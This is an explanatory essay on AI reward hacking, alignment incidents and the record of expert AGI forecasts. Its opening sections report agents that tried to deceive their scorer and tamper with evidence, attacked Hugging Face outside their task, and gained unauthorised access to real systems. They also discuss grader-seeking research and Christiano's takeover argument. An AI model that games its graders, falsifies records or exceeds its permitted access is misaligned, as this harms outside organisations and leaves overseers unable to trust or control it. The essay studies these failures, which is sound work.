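The agents kept going because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could already have passed. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the evidence. One agent coordinated much of this work and handed out hundreds of assignments. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that it seemed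 to be aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing the answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

This is close to the case Russell described, except that the agents acted through a computer network rather than a robot arm. Some of their attempts failed, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale.

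The investigation had limits too. Three people spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 very long records, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators wrote that no redactions were important to their conclusions, apart from any they noted.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay by two writers who disclaim any expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Undetected cheating had earned rewards in training, and OpenAI then switched off its usual safeguards and gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a badly secured environment. The essay adds that every high-profile incident has involved models in settings designed to test their limits.

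Most of this account is plausible, but explaining how the danger arises does little to reduce it. Agents that are rewarded for undetected cheating are reward hacking, and worries about reward hacking have never depended on agents having volition. The point about test settings is stronger, since an incident on a cybersecurity test with the safeguards off is poor evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same. But unlike the blackmail test, this one was meant to measure hacking skill. OpenAI had not tried to make its agents conspire or attack another company, and Hugging Face was not part of the test.

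Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. At least part of the error was therefore the models' false belief about their environment, which can do as much damage as a wrong goal. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

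The false-belief explanation fits a later incident less well. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model was again running without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases.

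The basic failure was predictable from the boat race. An agent that learns from a score may pursue the score at the expense of the task, and more skill makes it better at doing so. CoinRun had shown that an agent can stay competent while it does the wrong thing. Neither game could show how an agent would behave once it could reason about its scorer. The boat circled because circling had already been rewarded thousands of times, whereas the July agents acted on a mistaken theory of how someone would judge them. Some of them also ran experiments that risked their own success to get information for the rest, which a study of a single boat could not have predicted. No game result could show how common such behavior would be or how bad it would get.

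### Learning to please the grader

When a model does what its grader rewards, an observer can't easily tell whether it is seeking the reward or treating the grader's preferences as evidence of what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish these motives. Python programmers can often write the same operation as either a loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension. If researchers convince a model that its grader prefers comprehensions and it starts writing them, it may be seeking reward, or it may assume that the user likes them too.

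The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, therefore trained a model further on invented documents, from which it learned that the grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. The direction in which the model's behavior then shifted showed whose preferences influenced it more.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency the July agents showed. But it comes from one run of one older model, and is weak evidence about products that do get safety training.

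Varied training may be one reason for the shift. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare habits that each suit one task with explicit reasoning about what will earn reward, which works on all of the tasks. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

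To see how this could happen, suppose that on each task, a habit suited to that task starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and that both always earn full reward. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of any approach that succeeded.

- With 20 rounds on a single task, both strategies double 20 times. The habit is still 1,000 times as common.
- With ten rounds on each of two tasks, each habit doubles ten times, while reasoning about the grader doubles 20 times because it works on both. It gains a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and draws level.
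- With one round on each of 20 tasks, each habit doubles only once. Reasoning about the grader gains a factor of 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, and ends up more than 500 times as common as the habit.

This is consistent with CoinRun, where more variety fixed the problem, because in both cases variety works against strategies that succeed only under some conditions. In CoinRun, running to the right was such a strategy, and moving the coin exposed it. When a language model trains on thousands of graded tasks, doing whatever the grader rewards works across them. Sincerely trying to help the user also works on most tasks, but it scores lower wherever the grader makes a mistake. More variety can't fix that unless the grading also improves.

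The example assumes that reasoning about the grader always works and has no drawbacks. Real models make mistakes when they guess what a grader will reward, as the July agents did, and developers can penalise the reasoning when they find it. So the theory gives a reason to expect reward-seeking under certain conditions, but experiments still have to establish whether real training meets those conditions.

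### A high risk in three years and a low one in July

Paul Christiano helped invent the method that trains chatbots on human feedback, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that governments could no longer stop them.

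Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, starts from the same failure seen in the boat race. Training produces models that aim for high scores, and they increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control.

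Those two missing elements are a large part of what the sceptics dispute. An agent that only wants to pass a test has no obvious reason to take control of a government. Christiano's argument needs a further step, in which agents that want high scores learn that people can lower those scores or switch the agents off, and then act to prevent it. The July agents had not taken that step, but they did try to deceive a scorer and alter the evidence against them, which makes the step easier to imagine.

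His estimates are also personal judgements. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he said no mathematical model supported them. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies developed AI as fast as they could, but he expected them to go more slowly and the chance to be much lower. In September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

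About three weeks before the lectures, METR had published a more reassuring judgement about a narrower question. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this claim by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

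In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they relied mainly on the argument that the models were not yet capable enough, and much less on the safeguards or on Anthropic's success in giving the models the right goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but did not redact anything.

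Christiano's and METR's views are compatible. METR judged one company's models as they were in July, while Christiano was talking about what several companies might build over the next three years. If the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, it could rise as they improve, even if their goals get no worse. Christiano cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems had completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier, and by November they completed about 40%.

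METR assessed Anthropic's July models again in November, this time for the risk that AI might speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such research. Faster research would shorten the period in which limited capabilities can keep the risk low.

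## How forecasts drawn from these demonstrations turned out

Nobody can check Christiano's three-year warning until late 2029. Forecasts made around the time of the Atari and Go results are easier to judge because some of the dates they predicted have passed.

### Five years, a few centuries and Mars

In a 2014 comment under Lanier's essay on Edge, Elon Musk wrote that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast AI was progressing, and that he did not mean narrow AI. He placed the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". The comment later disappeared from the site, but International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quoted it. A longer copy in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* shows what kind of danger he meant. He wrote that leading AI companies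 thought they could control "digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from "escaping into the Internet".

Musk's ten years ended in late 2024 without anything of the kind. The nearest match, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, came less than two years late, but those agents were not superintelligences, so counting it would be generous. Musk could reply that he had predicted only a risk, but no outcome could have disproved that prediction. His evidence was also weaker than he implied. DeepMind's best-known results over the next five years were in Go, chess and StarCraft, which showed fast progress but were not dangerous. In the week the *Nature* paper on Atari came out, Player.One had already contrasted his comment with the program's failures and suggested that Bill Gates's "a few decades" might be a better guide.

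Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in the essay that Robohub published the same year. He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". If researchers were "spectacularly lucky", he wrote, the next 30 years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and robots using it probably wouldn't be aware of people in any serious way.

Twelve years later, no AI system has clearly shown malice, so the first claim still stands. The lizard forecast already looks too low, at least for software. The July agents ran experiments, divided up work and tried to predict how someone would judge them. A lizard can do none of this, but no current robot can feed and protect itself in the wild as a lizard does.

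Brooks supported his long timescale with an analogy to flight. People had built winged machines for over a century before one could land on a branch like a bird, and they got there mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling, not by adding computing power. He thought more computation was similarly unlikely to produce machines that understand the world. Language models are the main evidence against him, since much of their improvement came from more computation and more data. The same essay cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts' dates looked no different from other people's. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, which is a good reason to distrust his own forecast of centuries as much as Musk's of ten years.

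Andrew Ng, who had led the cat project with Jeff Dean, was by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In March 2016, Fortune quoted him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He had explained the comparison a year earlier in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he didn't know, and that it was too far away for him to work on productively.

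Ng's main reason was that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was that translation programs had processed far more parallel Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was right that people learn from much less data, and they still need far less than language models do. But a program that learns inefficiently can become very good if its developers have enough data, so the inefficiency was weak evidence about when human-level AI would arrive. New ideas did prove necessary, and one of the most important, the transformer, arrived in 2017.

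Ng's claim about productive work has held up less well. OpenAI described its circling boat in the same year as his Mars remark, and the following year Christiano and others published early work on the human-feedback methods that developers now use to train chatbots. Ng did not object to other people studying the problem, and told the 2016 audience that they could start committees but he didn't want to be on one.

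In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks later wrote that language models "cannot reason at all", and that people who say otherwise will badly mispredict how well the technology works. His own position has been a poor guide to this, because anyone who relied on it would not have expected a language model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. His third law, that rare special cases take decades to find and fix, has done better. He thought brute computing power had removed this problem from chess, where nothing outside the rules can happen, but KataGo's repeated losses to rings of stones in Go suggest that even a closed game can still have such cases.

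### Unlimited practice came early, fast learning came late

Musk, Brooks and Ng became widely quoted partly because their views differed so much. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of forecasts from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and AI Impacts repeated it in 2022 and 2023.

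The researchers estimated when various tasks would become feasible, counting a task as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The table gives the year by which the median researcher thought each task had a 50% chance of being feasible. The forecasts made in 2016 are taken from Levermore (2023), who scored them, and those made in 2022 from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

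| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | Agent57 beat the human reference on 57 games in 2020 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | 2025 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2021 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |
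| Match a novice at any computer game within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Not by early 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 2024–25 | 2032 | Not by early 2023 |

Levermore and Alexander both counted the Atari task as unmet in 2023, but Grace, in *Atari early*, thought Agent57 had probably met it, six years before the median forecast. Agent57 played only 57 of several hundred games, but researchers had chosen 50 of those at random from a list of eligible games, so she expected that a well-funded laboratory could soon handle the rest. Her case seems stronger. Alexander's table also describes the task as beating the best human players, while the survey specified only professional testers.

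It is less clear whether AlphaStar met the StarCraft milestone. Its online results did not show that it could beat the very best players half the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 survey, also requires the program to play from video of the screen, but AlphaStar received data about the units.

The Atari and StarCraft tasks allowed unlimited practice, and machines met them early or nearly did. The tasks in the last three rows limit practice, and progress on them was slower. The survey's note on Go estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life, roughly a hundredth of what AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The researchers seem to have underestimated how much enormous amounts of practice could achieve, and to have expected machines to learn from limited practice too soon. Angry Birds is an exception, since it allowed unlimited practice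 and the researchers were 90% sure that a machine would win by 2022.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that fast learning had improved a great deal by September 2026. Those games don't advance until the player acts, so the results don't settle the survey's question about computer games in general. But the 2016 estimate that AI would learn a new game like a novice by 2026 now looks more reasonable than the 2022 estimate of 2032.

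### How the same experts looked prescient and then foolish

Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey had been achieved by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Multiplying or dividing the time to all their forecast dates by 1.5 would have worsened the score.

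The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI achieved earlier than the median forecast and none that it achieved later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so early. They forecast 2027 for a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker, but Alexander's judges thought one had reached that level in 2019. The chatbot ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, could do five more of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to be four to ten years away.

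Alexander suspects that people often give a sensible-sounding number of years, such as "about six years" for a moderately hard problem, whatever year it is. If the problem is then solved in 2023, people who gave that answer in 2016 look prescient and those who gave it in 2022 look foolish. The data partly support this, since the typical forecast date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if people had only repeated a habitual number, and not at all if they had held a fixed view of the future and received no new information.

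The wording of a question also affected the forecasts. For Go played with only as much practice as a human gets, the median forecast was 8.5 years when Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the year with an even chance of success. They asked other researchers for the probability of success by a given year, and combining both sets of answers raised the median to 17.6 years. Researchers who give such different answers to equivalent questions probably don't have a precise forecast in mind.

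### Chatbots moved the date that games had not

Survey respondents also forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported 2059, later corrected to 2060, and described the wait as about eight years shorter than before, although six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

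AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Agent57 all appeared between the two surveys. They may have changed some researchers' minds, but the combined forecast hardly moved. In a separate 2019 survey, people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but this change was too uncertain to show a real trend (Horowitz, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*).

In the autumn 2023 survey, the date moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since then. The organisers had also invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but found no sign that this made a notable difference. The timing suggests that systems people could talk to changed expert opinion more than superhuman game play did, though a survey can't establish why people changed their minds.

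These dates also depend on wording. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task, but 2116 as the date when they could take over every occupation. Doing every task should include doing every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

In both 2016 and 2022, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. But the share who ranked the problem Russell describes, badly specified objectives, among the most important in the field rose from 5% to 21%, while the forecast date for human-level AI stayed almost the same.

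### Montezuma's Revenge as a condition for general AI

The forecasting website Metaculus combines many people's predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with good records. One of its most popular questions is when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI. Alexander wrote in 2023 that, to qualify, a system has to do well on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a conversation test. One of the required games is Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which DQN scored zero.

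In 2020 that condition looked like a sensible test of exploration. Agent57 then scored above the human reference on the game, but it couldn't take an exam or hold a conversation. Language models later did well at both without learning to play Atari games. Because the question requires one system to meet every condition, it is a good test of the third step, from a general method to one system that does many tasks. The same requirement means that a program useful in thousands of jobs could still fail because nobody had set it up to play the 1984 game.

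Metaculus forecasters have done less well on AI than on other subjects. They beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on 56 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, compared with 1.25 points on all 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions. The AI questions may just have been harder.

### General systems came from predicting text

In 2023 Levermore noted that AI had progressed faster in text and programming than the 2016 forecasts predicted, and more slowly in games and robotics. The most general systems came from work on text and programming.

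Language models start by learning to predict the next word. Given "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase was too", a network that has learned only which words are common might continue with "big". To predict "small" reliably, it needs some information about how containers work. Other documents contain translations, sums, arguments and computer programs, so a network can practice thousands of tasks through one training method. This is how a single network came to do many things without an engineer supplying a score for each.

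A system trained only to predict text will continue text, including mistakes and bad advice. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. At first the reward came mostly from people's preferences between answers, and later much of it came from problems a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

Several of these ingredients had already appeared in the image and game results. The cat network learned from unlabelled data, and AlphaGo Zero learned from practice games with a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero also relied on search to choose its moves, and language models similarly do better on hard problems when they can reason at length before answering. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation, the learning method from its Dota program, to train language models on human feedback.

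But little in the games suggested that the main ingredient would be an enormous store of human writing. AlphaGo Zero succeeded without human games, which seemed to point instead to self-play, the approach Sutskever favored. Ng focused on supervised learning, which depends on labelled examples. He wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that it still produced almost all the value of deep learning. His cat project had been an early attempt to learn without labelled examples.

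People who saw the Atari program as a sign that general systems were closer than Brooks thought were right about that, but mostly wrong about how such systems would be built. Someone who extended the trend from Atari to Go would have expected a system that learned everything from its own experience.

### Where general ability stood in late 2026

The largest known error in these surveys concerns mathematics. In 2023, researchers expected that AI would need 27 years, until 2050, to be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The survey required the AI to work without further human help once it had the list of problems. A result from October meets that condition more clearly. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model, without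 human input, found the core of a method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is.

METR measures progress by how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts this at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. These are largely software tasks, so the trend does not show how long a robot could work on physical tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen.

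Research without a clear answer to check has been harder to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already had information about the human method.

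The Free Press Journal reported in October that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis thought general intelligence was two to three years away. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In 2023 the surveyed researchers had put only a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2027, but that is a much more demanding standard than Legg's. Hassabis and Legg know more than most people about what is coming, but Musk had also relied on inside knowledge of DeepMind, and his dates were still wrong.

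### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that no result would ever bring general agreement that artificial general intelligence was close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. When students were alone, 75% reacted, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. He thought people held back mainly because they feared looking foolish. A fire alarm, he argued, is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

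He argued that AI results are always like the smoke, because people can say that the task turned out to be easier than expected. That was largely true of Deep Blue and chess. AlphaGo worried him more because its methods seemed more general, but he admitted that he didn't know whether a win at Go meant AGI was ten years away. He also described a panel of famous researchers who had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years, and after a silence, two of them tentatively answered. He concluded that people should start work on safety without waiting for a sign that everyone accepted.

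One reader who expected AI to take longer replied that seeing no sign of AGI is still weak evidence that it isn't close. That is true, but it doesn't undermine the practical advice the reader was answering, because some problems take a long time to solve.

Yudkowsky's prediction about disagreement has held up well. OpenAI and the makers of ARC-AGI-3 still disagreed about AGI after GPT-6 Astra mastered the test. It is harder to judge his prediction that people would be too embarrassed to say AGI was perhaps ten years off until "very soon before the end". Prominent researchers now publicly say it is two or three years off, but that doesn't show whether he overestimated their reluctance or the end is close.
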